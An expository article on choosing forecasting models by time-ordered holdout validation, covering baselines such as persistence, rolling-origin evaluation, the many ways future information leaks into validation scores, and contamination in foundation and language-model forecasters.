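# Choosing between forecasting models on the most recent data: time-ordered holdout validation and its pitfalls

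## How a time-ordered holdout chooses between a learned model and a simple baseline

Time-ordered holdout validation is a way to choose between forecasting models. The forecaster sets aside the later part of a data series, fits each model to the earlier part, and compares the models' errors on the later part. The method suits any quantity recorded at regular intervals, such as sales, electricity demand or inflation.

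Forecasters often choose between a learned model and a baseline. A learned model, such as a regression, a neural network or a collection of decision trees, has parameters that an algorithm fits to data. A baseline is a simple forecast with little or nothing to fit, such as the guess that next month's sales will equal this month's. Learned models take more work to build and maintain, so forecasters usually want evidence that the extra work will reduce errors. *Model validation*, a university course text, advises analysts to stop work on a new model that does not meaningfully beat the baseline or the method already in use.

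### Terms and baselines

The forecast origin is the moment at which the forecaster makes a forecast, and only data available by then may go into it. The horizon is how far after the origin the predicted value lies. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, write a forecast from origin t at horizon h as

ŷ(t+h) = g(X(t), θ)

where X(t) is everything known at the origin, g is the model and θ stands for its parameters. A learned model may have millions of parameters. The usual baselines have none, or one:

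- Persistence, also known as the naive or no-change forecast, repeats the latest value: ŷ(t+h) = y(t).
- The seasonal last value repeats the value from one season ago: ŷ(t+h) = y(t+h−m), where m is the length of the season and h is no longer than m. The forecast for next January is last January's figure.
- The historical mean is the average of y(1) to y(t), whatever the horizon.

The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* explains that each of these baselines is the best possible forecast for some kind of series. The historical mean is optimal when values scatter at random around a fixed level. Persistence is optimal for a random walk, in which each value equals the one before it plus an unpredictable shock. The seasonal last value is optimal when each value equals the one a season earlier plus such a shock. No learned model can really outperform persistence on a random walk, so any lead in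 the scores is luck. Wind speeds and stock prices are close to random walks, according to Hewamalage and colleagues.

The baseline therefore has to suit the series. Persistence is a weak baseline for strongly seasonal data because it always lags behind the season, and Hewamalage and colleagues complain that published machine-learning papers regularly report beating baselines this weak. When the baseline is suitable, the difference in accuracy is often small. *Low-hanging fruit* cites Steve Morlidge's study of several businesses, in which half of the forecasts did no better than persistence.

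### The last-window holdout, step by step

Data must be held out because a model's fit to the past is a poor guide to its forecasts. *Forecasting competitions*, a chapter of the same textbook, fits four curves of increasing flexibility to twelve months of a demand series: a flat line, a sloping line, a parabola and a cubic. The more flexible the curve, the more closely it fits those twelve months and the worse it forecasts the following six, because the extra flexibility fits noise. Comparing models by their fit to past data would nearly always favour the learned model over the baseline.

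The simplest remedy is the last-window holdout, which uses only the most recent window for validation. Suppose a distributor has four years (208 weeks) of weekly sales data and orders stock once a quarter, so it needs a forecast for each of the next 13 weeks.

1. Cut the data by date. Weeks 1 to 195 become the training period and weeks 196 to 208 the validation period.
2. Fit both candidates on the training period alone. The learned model estimates its parameters from weeks 1 to 195. Persistence just takes the sales of week 195.
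3. Forecast weeks 196 to 208 with both candidates, from the same forecast origin at the end of week 195.
4. Compute the same loss for both. A common one is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome with the sign ignored.
5. Choose the candidate with the lower loss.
6. Refit the winner on all 208 weeks and use it to forecast weeks 209 to 221.

Forecasting software has this routine built in. SAS's documentation page *Model Selection Step* describes fitting each candidate without the most recent periods, forecasting those periods and keeping the model with the best score. If the series is too short to spare any data, the software fits and scores the candidates over the full range. The length of the holdout window matters a good deal. SAS's *rob hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016) suggests holding out about the latest 20% of the history, and at least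 one full forecast horizon. For the distributor, 20% would be about 42 weeks, much more than the single quarter in the example.

Steps 2 and 3 are easy to get wrong. In step 2, the training data must include only what a forecaster could have known at the end of week 195, and analysts break this rule in many ways. In step 3, the two candidates need the same origin, so if the learned model is updated with each new week's sales, the baseline should be too. Persistence from a single origin gives a flat line across all 13 weeks, but when updated weekly it gives a copy of the series shifted by one week, which is a much stronger forecast.

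The loss in step 4 can also bias the comparison. The median of the possible outcomes minimises absolute error, while their mean minimises squared error. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method by absolute error but train only the proposed method to minimise it, which gives that method an advantage.

In step 6, the distributor deploys a model that it never scored. It scored a version fitted to 195 weeks, and the version fitted to 208 weeks will have somewhat different parameters. Wager (2019), in *Cross-Validation, Risk Estimation, and Model Selection*, distinguishes an algorithm, which turns data into a prediction rule, from the rule it produces, and treats cross-validation as a test of the algorithm. On that view, refitting is reasonable as long as 13 more weeks of data do not change the algorithm's behaviour much. This is hardly a concern for persistence, since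 refitting it only means using a newer number.

### Other ways to split the data

Outside forecasting, the standard tool is random cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the observations, splits them into K equal groups, or "folds", and validates on each fold in turn after fitting on the other K−1. This uses scarce data efficiently because every observation serves for both fitting and scoring. On a time series, though, the model that predicts week 100 may have trained on weeks 99 and 101, so the task becomes filling gaps instead of forecasting. Only the learned model can benefit from this, because the persistence baseline has nothing to fit and does not use week 101.

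Hewamalage and colleagues accept random splits for a model that predicts only from a series' own recent values, if the series is stationary (its statistical behaviour does not change over time) and the model's errors show no pattern from one date to the next. They recommend random splits mainly for short series, where a time-ordered split would leave too little data to train on.

Blocked cross-validation skips the shuffle, so each fold is an unbroken stretch of dates. Most validation weeks then have their neighbours in the same fold rather than in the training data. One variant also deletes a few observations on either side of each block to weaken the remaining link between training and validation data. For every block except the last, the training data still include later dates, so a model fitted partly on data from 2025 may be tested on 2023.

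Rolling-origin evaluation repeats a time-ordered holdout from successive forecast origins. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025), a guide to a software package, gives an example with 25 observations and a three-step horizon. The forecaster fits the model on observations 1 to 15 and forecasts 16 to 18, then fits on 1 to 16 and forecasts 17 to 19, and continues to observation 22, the last origin that leaves three observations to forecast. This gives eight forecasts at each horizon instead of one. The forecaster then averages each model's errors and picks the model with the lowest average.

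In that layout the training window grows with each step. A sliding window drops the oldest observation whenever it adds a new one, so its length stays constant. Growing windows suit short series because they keep all the data. Sliding windows are better when the distant past no longer resembles the present. The forecaster also has to decide whether to re-estimate the parameters at every origin or keep them fixed and only feed the model new data. Re-estimating takes little computation for a small statistical model but can be impractical for a large learned one that forecasts every five minutes.

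*Greykite* (2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, recommends using the same kind of window in validation as in deployment and making each validation period as long as the horizon that matters. The spacing of the forecast origins can also match deployment. *Model validation* gives the example of a grocer who orders every Wednesday for a sales week that starts on Friday. The grocer should move the origin forward one week at a time, because a forecast for Tuesday to Monday would be useless to the shop.

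None of these procedures gives an unbiased score for the winner. If two models are equally good and their validation scores vary by chance, the lower of the two scores will on average be lower than the true error, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. A forecaster who needs an honest figure keeps a separate test period, which plays no part in the choice. In the layout of Packt's *Performing forward-chaining cross-validation*, a tutorial, the last tenth of the dates becomes the test set and rolling-origin evaluation runs on the rest. The price is that the newest data, probably the most relevant, have no say in which model wins. (Many writers call any held-out data a "test set". Here validation data are what the forecaster uses to choose, and test data are what the forecaster looks at afterwards.)

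### Estimating an error and ranking two models

People use validation scores for two purposes. A stock manager deciding how much spare inventory to hold needs to know how large the deployed model's errors will be. A forecaster choosing between models needs to know only which model will have smaller errors. A validation procedure can be good for one of these purposes and bad for the other.

A holdout used to choose between two models has to rank them correctly, even if its error estimates are inaccurate. Suppose the learned model's later error will be 9.8 and the baseline's 10.2. A validation procedure that scores them at 10.1 and 9.9 is off by only 0.3 for each, but it picks the baseline, which is the wrong model. Another procedure scores them at 12.8 and 13.2, which would be useless for planning inventory but correctly favors the learned model. *Model Selection for Time Series Forecasting*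 (Cerqueira, Torgo and Soares, 2021) illustrates this with four models. The procedure whose estimates are closest to the true errors ranks the second-best model first and the worst model third, while a less accurate procedure ranks all four correctly.

Ranking can succeed where estimation fails because some of the noise is common to both scores. If L is a model's true error, each score is roughly

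score(learned) = L(learned) + c + e(learned)

score(baseline) = L(baseline) + c + e(baseline)

where c is the part of the luck that hits both models alike, such as a strike that made one quarter hard for anyone to predict, and each e is luck peculiar to one model. Subtracting one score from the other removes c. This works only if both models face the same dates.

Wager shows how large the effect can be. In 1,000 simulated datasets of 1,600 observations each, regression forests were noticeably more accurate than gradient boosting. When the two methods' cross-validation scores were plotted separately, their distributions were almost indistinguishable. But the scores rose and fell together from dataset to dataset, and the difference between them consistently favored the forests.

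Wager considers methods whose distance from the ideal predictor (the root-mean-square gap between the two predictions) shrinks like n^(−γ) as the number of observations n grows, with γ between 1/4 and 1/2. A method's excess squared error, which a comparison needs to detect, then shrinks like n^(−2γ). The noise shared by the methods' scores shrinks more slowly, like n^(−1/2), so it obscures the excess error in any single score. Subtracting one method's score from another's removes this shared noise. The noise specific to each method remains, but it shrinks like n^(−1/2−γ), faster than the excess error, so with enough data cross-validation picks the better method almost every time.

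That encouraging result holds only under narrow conditions. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) describes model selection as generally the harder of the two properties to analyse. It gives a case in which the chance of choosing the wrong model does not fall to zero as data accumulate, unless the analyst fits the models on a fraction of the data that shrinks toward zero and scores them on the rest. Wager's proof also assumes independent observations from a single unchanging distribution. Forecasters face drift, which is change over time in the process that generates the data. Under drift, the true difference L(learned) − L(baseline) may change sign between the validation window and the next quarter, and subtracting one model's score from the other's does not correct for that.

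### Five quarters and two different winners

Suppose the distributor runs a rolling-origin evaluation over the last five quarters, with origins at the end of weeks 143, 156, 169, 182 and 195, and gets these mean absolute errors. The last column is the relative error, which is the model's error divided by the baseline's on the same data. A value below 1 means the model is better.

| Quarter | Learned model | Baseline | Relative error |
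|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 12 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 11 | 10 | 1.1 |
| 5 (latest) | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Average | 10.8 | 10 | 1.08 |

If the holdout is only the last window, quarter 5, the learned model is chosen because its error is 8 and the baseline's is 10. If errors are averaged over all five windows, the baseline is chosen, with an error of 10 against the learned model's 10.8. The learned model would still be chosen on an average of the last two quarters, where its error is 9.5, but not on an average of the last three, where its error is 10.3.

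Choosing a model by the latest window assumes that whatever happened in quarter 5 will continue. It might, if customers' habits have shifted into a pattern the learned model can follow, or if the model needed 195 weeks of training data to forecast well and had only 143 at the first origin. Choosing by the average assumes that the next quarter will come from the same mix of conditions as the past five, and that the learned model's result in quarter 5 was luck. The baseline's error stayed at 10, which is weak evidence that the quarter wasn't simply easy to predict, since an easy quarter would probably have lowered both errors. The learned model alone could still have been lucky.

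The disagreement comes down to one number. Let p be the probability that the next quarter will be like quarter 5, with a learned-model error of 8. Otherwise the error will be 11.5, the average of the first four quarters, and the baseline's error will be 10 in either case. The learned model's expected error is then

8p + 11.5(1 − p) = 11.5 − 3.5p

which is below 10 when p is greater than 3/7, or about 43%. The last-window holdout in effect sets p to 1. The five-window average sets it to 1/5. Someone who knows that the distributor changed its product range before quarter 5 might reasonably put p above 43%, and someone who knows of no such change would have little reason to.

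Selection regret is the later loss of the chosen model minus the later loss of the best model available. Suppose the baseline's later error is 10. If the distributor picks the learned model and its error goes back to 12, the regret is 2. If the distributor picks the baseline and the learned model's error is 8 again, the regret is also 2. If the distributor picks the learned model and its error is 9, the regret is zero, even though the validation error of 8 was too optimistic.

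### The advice to use several test periods

Forecasters have long distrusted evaluation on a single holdout window. Hewamalage and colleagues credit J. Scott Armstrong and Michael Grohman with one of the first clear descriptions of rolling-origin evaluation, in 1972. *Sliding simulation* used data from the M-Competition, a contest between forecasting methods. It proposed choosing a method for each forecast horizon by its accuracy on data not used for fitting, so one method might supply the one-month forecast and another the six-month forecast.

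The usual reference for the advice is Tashman (2000), a review in the *International Journal of Forecasting*. Leonard Tashman observed that researchers had argued about which series and error measures to use but had not formally analysed how to set up the test itself. For individual series, he recommended rolling origins, re-estimating the coefficients as the origin moves, and using more than one test period. Hewamalage and colleagues report two of his reasons, which were that a forecaster needs enough forecasts at each horizon to judge a model and that the measured error should not depend on a particular phase of business. For example, a model's error over the Christmas season is a poor guide to its error in March. Svetunkov adds that one outlier or sudden change of level in a single holdout can make the poorer model score better.

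Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, follow the advice with a variant that repeats the holdout from randomly chosen origins. They also object that earlier studies put the holdout at a disadvantage by comparing a single holdout window with the many folds of cross-validation.

Tashman also found that few forecasting programs carried out such tests adequately. Practice is still mixed. *Greykite* selects the model with the lowest average error over all its rolling splits, while the routine described in SAS's documentation, last updated in March 2026, scores the candidates on a single holdout sample at the end of the series.

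## How information from the future gets into a validation score

Leakage means fitting or scoring a model with information that would not have been available at the forecast origin. It usually makes the validation score better than the model's later performance. The distributor is comparing a learned model with persistence from the end of week 195, so anything that depends on events after that week is a leak. It can enter through the training rows, an input, a scaling factor or the parameters of a model that someone else trained.

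Leakage is widespread in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, gathered 22 reviews from 17 fields that had found errors in machine-learning papers. All 22 reported leakage, in a total of 294 papers. That count is a lower bound, because most reviewers did not check the papers' code. The reviews were not a representative sample of research, so they cannot be used to estimate an overall rate of leakage. Princeton University's running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Only four of its 41 reviews mention temporal leakage, in which a model trains on data from after the test date. Mistakes in preparing the data are more common, so ordering the data by date does not remove every leak.

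### Neighbouring dates on both sides of a split

Random cross-validation creates overlap between neighbouring weeks, and the way data is usually arranged for learned models makes that overlap worse. In the layout that Hewamalage and colleagues describe, each row holds several consecutive values as inputs and the next value as the target. With 12 inputs, the row for week 100 has the sales of weeks 88 to 99 as inputs and the sales of week 100 as its target. The rows for weeks 101 to 112 all include the sales of week 100 as an input. If the row for week 100 is held out for validation and any of those later rows are used for training, the training data contains the value that the model has to predict.

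Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect on LSTM networks, a kind of neural network for sequences. They compared building the rows before splitting the data with building them afterwards. Building them before the split typically changed the root-mean-square error by less than 5% when they cut the data into two or three parts. The error changed more under ten-fold cross-validation. One likely reason is that most folds have training data on both sides, while a single cut leaves few training rows that overlap the validation period.

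The simplest remedy is to cut by date and then build the rows. Forecasters who want to validate on every part of the record can instead use blocked cross-validation with a gap on either side of each block, which Cerqueira and colleagues describe under the name hv-blocked cross-validation. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* (2023) sets out the version for a single observation. To score observation t out of T, the analyst fits the model on

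1, …, t−l−1 and t+l+1, …, T

so that l observations on each side of t go unused. Setting l to zero gives ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation. For rows with 12 inputs, l must be at least 12 to remove every row that contains the value being predicted.

Another variant keeps the random folds and deletes every training row too close to any validation row. Cerqueira and colleagues warn that this can leave too little data to fit the model properly. The distributor's 208 weeks give 196 rows with 12 inputs each. With ten random folds and a 12-week gap, fewer than a tenth of the training rows would remain, because nearly every row has a validation row within 12 weeks. If the validation rows form a single block, the same gap removes at most 24 training rows.

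### Targets that reach across the cut

A time-ordered cut can still leak future information if the targets span several weeks. Suppose the learned model predicts total sales over the next 13 weeks, and the rows are sorted by forecast origin and cut at week 195. A training row with its origin at week 190 has the total sales of weeks 191 to 203 as its target, and the last eight of those weeks belong to the validation period.

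The remedy is to drop every training row whose target ends after week 195. Analysts in finance call this purging. Here it removes the 12 rows with origins from week 183 to week 194. In real use, these rows would not be available at the end of week 195 anyway, because their targets, such as the total for weeks 191 to 203, would not yet be known.

An embargo removes training rows for some time after the validation period. It matters when training data follow a validation block, as in blocked cross-validation, because the inputs of the first rows after the block include outcomes from the block. *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, lists embargo windows among its remedies for leakage. A last-window holdout needs no embargo because no training data follow the validation period. Widening the gap between training and validation further than purging requires can bias the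 comparison, because the learned model would train on older data than it would have in deployment, while persistence would still start from the latest value.

Overlapping targets also produce correlated errors. The 13-week totals from origins 100 and 101 share 12 weeks, so a strike in week 105 spoils both forecasts. Hansen (2010), in *Multi-Step Forecast Model Selection*, showed that leave-one-out cross-validation and standard selection formulas such as Akaike's are biased for forecasts several steps ahead. For one-step forecasts, the number of parameters determines how far a model's fit to past data understates its forecast error, but for longer horizons the gap also depends on the correlation between errors.

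### When random cross-validation is valid

Random splits can be valid for some time-series models. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that ordinary K-fold cross-validation is valid if the model is purely autoregressive, meaning that it predicts a series only from the series' own past values, and its errors are uncorrelated. The errors are uncorrelated, for example, when the model includes all the past values that matter, even if it also includes some that don't. Bergmeir and colleagues say such models are very common with machine-learning methods.

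The result is compatible with the example of week 100, even though that week's sales appear among the training inputs, because they are used there only to predict later weeks. If the model has captured everything that past values reveal about week 100, the unexplained part of that week's sales is a new shock. Fitting the relation between inputs and targets in other rows gives the model almost no information about that shock.

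According to Cerqueira and colleagues, Bergmeir and colleagues supported the theory by simulating 1,000 stationary series of 200 values from each of three artificial processes. When the model was correctly specified, cross-validation estimated its error more accurately than a time-ordered holdout did. In the multi-author review *Forecasting* (2020), Bergmeir adds that the condition on errors holds especially for models that overfit. This is useful because overfitting is the main fault that forecasters hope to catch in flexible learned models.

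A forecaster can check the condition with CVar, an R function that runs the procedure and then applies a Ljung-Box test for correlation between a model's errors at different dates. According to Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a copy of the function's manual page, a significant result suggests that the model underfits. The cross-validated errors may then be too low, and the forecaster should not use them.

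Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Write μ for the expected value of an observation given the past, ε for its shock and m for the prediction of a model fitted without that observation. The expected cross-validation score is then

average of ε² − 2 × average of mε + average of (μ − m)²

The first term is the same for every model, and the last is what the forecaster wants to compare. Selection is unbiased only if the middle term is zero on average, which requires the prediction to be unrelated to the shock. In a time series the two are generally related. The shock in week 100 changes that week's sales, which become an input to later training rows and so affect the fitted parameters used to predict week 100.

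The bias can differ between models, so it can change which one scores best. A persistence forecast doesn't have this bias, because its prediction for week 100 is the sales of week 99, which were fixed before the shock arrived. Lusompa's proof does not establish the size of the bias, which disappears as the series gets longer. The bias is also zero for the last observation in the record, because there is no later data for its shock to affect. The same is true of every validation observation in a time-ordered holdout, because all the training data come earlier.

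The conditions set by Bergmeir and colleagues often fail. Many learned models are not purely autoregressive because they use prices, promotions or weather as well as past sales. *Econometrics of Machine Learning Methods in Economic Forecasting* notes that misspecified models have correlated errors, and so do forecasts with overlapping horizons. If the data drift and the validation weeks are scattered at random, the model has usually trained on weeks from before and after any change, so the score does not measure how well it forecasts after a change it has never seen. Still, the losses from imperfect selection can be small. Over 3,111 series, Cerqueira and colleagues found that they averaged 0.28% to 0.58% across ten validation methods, though all the candidates were autoregressive models that forecast one step ahead.

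### Scaling, imputation and feature selection

Data preparation can leak future information even when the model trains only on weeks 1 to 195. Many learned models work better if the analyst first rescales the data to run from 0 to 1. Suppose sales peaked at 800 units through week 195 and reached 1,000 in week 203. If the analyst rescales using the maximum of the whole record, the training data reach only 0.8, so the scaling gives the model information about higher sales to come.

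Filling in missing values (imputation) causes a similar problem. If the sales figure for week 195 is missing, drawing a line between weeks 194 and 196 uses a validation outcome to complete the training data. This leak would also help persistence, which repeats the value for week 195. Feature selection is often more harmful. An analyst may start with 200 possible inputs and keep the ten that correlate best with sales over all 208 weeks. Some of the ten will have been chosen because they happened to match sales in weeks 196 to 208.

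The remedy is to treat every preparation step as part of the model. The analyst computes scaling factors, fills gaps and chooses inputs using the training period alone, then applies the same rules to the validation period. In a rolling-origin evaluation, the analyst must repeat this at each origin. For example, in a stock-index experiment in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) fitted the scaling on data from 2015 to 2019 and applied it unchanged to 2020.

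### Inputs revised after the forecast date

Historical databases often hold the latest figures for a past date, which may differ from those available at the time. Suppose the learned model uses a monthly index of consumer spending, and the statistics office published 101 for March but revised it to 98 in June. A database that keeps only the latest version supplies 98 to a forecast made in April. The revision may reflect information about the sales that the model has to predict.

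The US energy company Enron is an extreme case of data being revised later. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) note that in 2002 Enron drastically changed its reported earnings for 1998 to 2001, and that many databases no longer show the original figures. A model that is given the restated earnings for 2000 when it is tested on forecasts from that year has information that investors didn't have at the time.

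Point-in-time data solve this problem. Each figure carries two dates, the period it describes and the day on which that version became available. For each forecast origin, the analyst takes the latest version available by then. Economists call the set of figures available on a given day a data vintage. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, calls for this kind of reconstruction, including revisions. The second date also prevents a simpler mistake, which is to use the March index in a forecast made on 31 March when the office does not publish it until late April. (Outcomes can arrive late too, which affects how recent the validation window can be.)

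If the series being forecast is itself subject to revision, the persistence baseline should repeat the figure that forecasters could see at the forecast origin, because the revised figure may be closer to the next value.

Some inputs are not available at the forecast origin in any version. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure using patients' prescriptions for blood-pressure drugs, which usually follow the diagnosis. A distributor would make the same mistake by using the number of customer returns in a week to predict that week's sales. The choice of series can also leak information from the future. If the distributor validates only on products still in the catalogue today, it excludes the products that failed during the validation period.

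### Tuning on the window that is then reported

Most learned models have settings that the fitting algorithm does not choose, such as the depth of a decision tree or the number of passes a neural network makes over its training data. Too many passes lead to overfitting, so in early stopping the analyst checks the error on held-out data after each pass and keeps the version with the lowest error. If the held-out data are weeks 196 to 208, the outcomes in those weeks have helped determine the model, and its error on them is too low to compare fairly with that of persistence, which has no settings to adjust.

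The distributor can avoid this with a second holdout inside the training period:

1. Fit the network on weeks 1 to 182 and use weeks 183 to 195 to choose the settings and the number of passes.
2. Refit it on weeks 1 to 195 with those choices.
3. Score it against persistence on weeks 196 to 208.

The analyst can also cause the same leak by hand. If they look at the errors for weeks 196 to 208, add an input that explains the worst one and rerun the comparison, they have tuned the model on the validation window.

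### Forecasting models trained on other people's data

Time-series foundation models are large models trained on many series from different fields. A user can apply one to a new series without fitting it, which is called zero-shot forecasting. The distributor could give such a model the sales from weeks 1 to 195 and use it to forecast the next 13 weeks. Splitting the sales record correctly does not guarantee a fair test, because the developer may have trained the model on data from those 13 weeks.

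Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 of these models, published at leading machine-learning venues and their workshops up to January 2026. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been used to pretrain or fine-tune any of the models, so very few could support a fair zero-shot comparison of all 22. For example, some developers trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand, while others used it as a zero-shot test. Matching datasets by name is unreliable because different archives rescale, shorten and rename the same data. Meyer and colleagues found that a set of hourly traffic data seems to appear in both the training data and the test data in the published evaluation of TimesFM, a Google model.

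A private sales record is unlikely to be in any public archive, but it may resemble series that are. Meyer and colleagues report an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz with 2024 passenger numbers for Madrid's public transport. Rodrigo and Ortiz trained one model on bus, train and road traffic up to the start of the test period, and another on the same series through the end of the test period. Neither model was trained on metro data, but metro use is much easier to predict when the number of bus passengers on the same day is known. On the metro series, the mean absolute error was 439 for the first model and 248 for the second, 43% lower.

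Nearly all the training series in Madrid were closely related to the target, which favours leakage, so Meyer and colleagues also tested a case with few related series. They trained small neural networks to forecast the American S&P 500, using 484 series that included seven other stock indices. In one version the indices stopped in December 2019, and in the other they continued through 2020, including the pandemic crash. Up to the start of May 2020, the average error on the S&P 500 was about 217 in the first version and 190 in the second. Including the 2020 index data reduced the error in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the year the two versions were equally accurate. The result comes from a single crash that hit every market at once, so it is weak evidence about ordinary periods. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the size of the effect in real foundation models is still largely unknown.

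They propose that test data should be new and begin after the latest date in the training data of any model in the comparison. If the distributor's comparison includes a foundation model whose training data end at week 190, only the most recent window of a rolling-origin evaluation over the past five quarters is free of contamination. The forecaster then has to rely on that single window, despite the longstanding advice to use several.

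### Language models and questions about the past

Some forecasters use language models to estimate the probability of events, or to turn documents into inputs for another model. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) considers models that read central-bank statements. A model trained on the economic commentary of 2021 and 2022 may appear to infer from a 2021 statement that inflation is about to rise, when it has memorised what happened. One test gives the model only the date and asks for the outcome. A correct answer cannot come from reading the statement, although some correct answers will be lucky guesses.

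Paleka and colleagues examined how researchers test language models on past questions, and found several leaks besides memorisation. One is that the choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher in 2025 includes the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, because its answer is already known. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the answer can only be no. In one published set, at least 3.8% of the questions had resolved early in a way that left nothing to forecast, and in another, at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason. Researchers can avoid this leak by including a question only if every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the evaluation.

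Search tools also leak information from the future, because web pages change without a new publication date and search engines rank old pages using later data. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages dated before December 2018, and the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became widely known only in the pandemic. They suggest searching a stored collection of pages with reliable dates.

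A model's stated training cutoff is another weak safeguard. Developers publish it to tell users when answers may be out of date, and later training can add information from after that date. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a buffer of a few months after the cutoff, or testing only on events after the model's release. They do not prove that these faults inflated any particular published result.

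A common check for memorisation compares a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie compared five leading models' accuracy on earlier and later questions, all of which resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the models could not have memorised any answers. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions because they had fresher background knowledge about events closer to their cutoff. An auditor would normally read this difference in accuracy as leakage. Zhang and Stadie prove that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can separate such legitimate knowledge from memorisation.

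Zhang and Stadie offer two ways to distinguish leakage from the normal loss of accuracy as a model's knowledge goes stale. The first is to look for a sudden jump in error at the training cutoff, which indicates leakage because legitimate knowledge should fade gradually after the training data ends, while memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. The second is to run another model whose training ended before any of the test questions resolved. The change in its accuracy between earlier and later questions shows how much of the first model's change is due to freshness, but only if the two models' knowledge goes stale at the same rate. In five models that the usual check would have flagged, they found no significant leakage at the cutoffs they tested, though they could have missed some if outcomes entered the training data slowly.

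### How a leak changes the choice

A leak that lowers both candidates' errors equally doesn't change their ranking. Paleka and colleagues make this point about questions with obvious answers, but add that some systems may exploit such flaws better than others. The difference should be especially large between a flexible learned model and persistence, which forecasts the last observed value. Persistence has no parameters that could store leaked information, so a leak affects its score only if it changes that last value.

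A small leak can change which model scores better. Zhang and Stadie model leakage as moving the forecast a fraction w of the way from its leak-free value to the true outcome. This multiplies the absolute error by (1−w) and the squared error by (1−w)², so a w of one half cuts the squared error by 75%. In the distributor's first four quarters, the learned model's average error was 11.5 and the baseline's was 10. A leak with w above about 13% would bring the learned model's error below the baseline's. A w of 30% would bring it to about 8, which is what the learned model scored in the fifth quarter. If the analyst had tuned the model on that quarter, its sudden improvement would be suspect.

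Leaks can also favour larger models over smaller ones. Meyer and colleagues summarise an experiment in which Aksu and colleagues compared two versions of Moirai, a foundation model that comes in three sizes. The earlier version had trained on 0.1% of the test data, and the new version on none of it. The earlier version's mean percentage error was lower by 4 percentage points for the small model, 13 for the medium one and 34 for the large one. These figures are rough because the two versions' training data also differed in other ways, and because six pairs of results appear under two different datasets in the published table, probably through a copying error.

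Kapoor and Narayanan's study of civil-war prediction is the clearest case of leakage reversing a conclusion. They found 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. Four of these claimed that complex models, such as large collections of decision trees, were much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes. Kapoor and Narayanan found errors in only those four. One team filled in missing values using the training and test data together, two wrongly reused a dataset with filled-in values, and the fourth used inputs that stood in for the outcome.

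Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors and reran the analyses. In three of the papers, the complex models were no better than logistic regression. In the fourth, their lead fell from 0.14 to 0.01 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The leaks had also raised logistic regression's scores, but the complex models could fit the false patterns better. After the corrections, the logistic regression models did about as well as the complex ones, even though researchers had designed them to explain past wars and had never tuned them for prediction.

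## Theory: what the latest window can misrepresent, and how long it should be

A last-window holdout can be free of leaks and still lead to the wrong choice of model, because the latest window may differ from the period when the chosen model is used. A longer window corrects some of these differences but also includes older data that may no longer apply.

### How a leak-free window can mislead

The distributor's validation window is one quarter long, so it covers one season. A learned model that has picked up the Christmas peak may easily beat persistence from October to December but have no advantage from January to March.

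A shock can also decide the ranking, depending largely on when it happens. *SynForecast* (2026) describes a test in which three methods forecast the last 18 months of artificial 144-month series, each with and without one sudden change of level. The seasonal last value lost no accuracy unless the change fell within the last season it copied. AutoETS, which fits exponential smoothing to the whole history, was slightly less accurate after any change at least six months back. NHITS, a neural network that used only the latest 18 months, did much worse after a change inside those months and was barely affected by earlier ones. If a competitor of the distributor closed shortly before week 195, the ranking partly reflects how long before. The next quarter may have no such shock, or one at a different time.

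Some outcomes are known only after a delay. If customers have eight weeks to return goods, at the end of week 208 the distributor has final sales figures only up to week 200. The latest complete 13-week window is weeks 188 to 200, and using provisional figures for the newest weeks would overstate sales. In systems that assess risk, the delay can span several windows, and *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that drift is most likely to go unnoticed during the delay.

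Late outcomes can distort a score when the delay depends on the outcome. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) simulated a classifier whose positive cases (frauds, for example) took 60 steps to confirm and whose negative cases took five. In a single run, its recall, the share of positives it caught, was 0.859 on the confirmed cases but 0.711 on all cases. However, in 200 runs of another simulation with similar delays, the average bias was close to zero.

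Outcomes that never arrive caused larger errors. A lender doesn't find out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. When Prati and de Faria revealed the outcome of every case the classifier approved but only a tenth of those it flagged, the measured recall was on average 0.43 too low.

The window may also contain an unusual mix of cases. Suppose the learned model's average error is 8 in ordinary weeks and 14 in weeks with a promotion, while the baseline's is 10 and 12. In a quarter with two promotion weeks, the learned model has the lower average error, 8.9 against 10.3. In a quarter with eight, the baseline does, 11.2 against 11.7. The distributor can correct for the mix by scoring the two kinds of week separately and weighting each score by the number of such weeks planned for the coming quarter.

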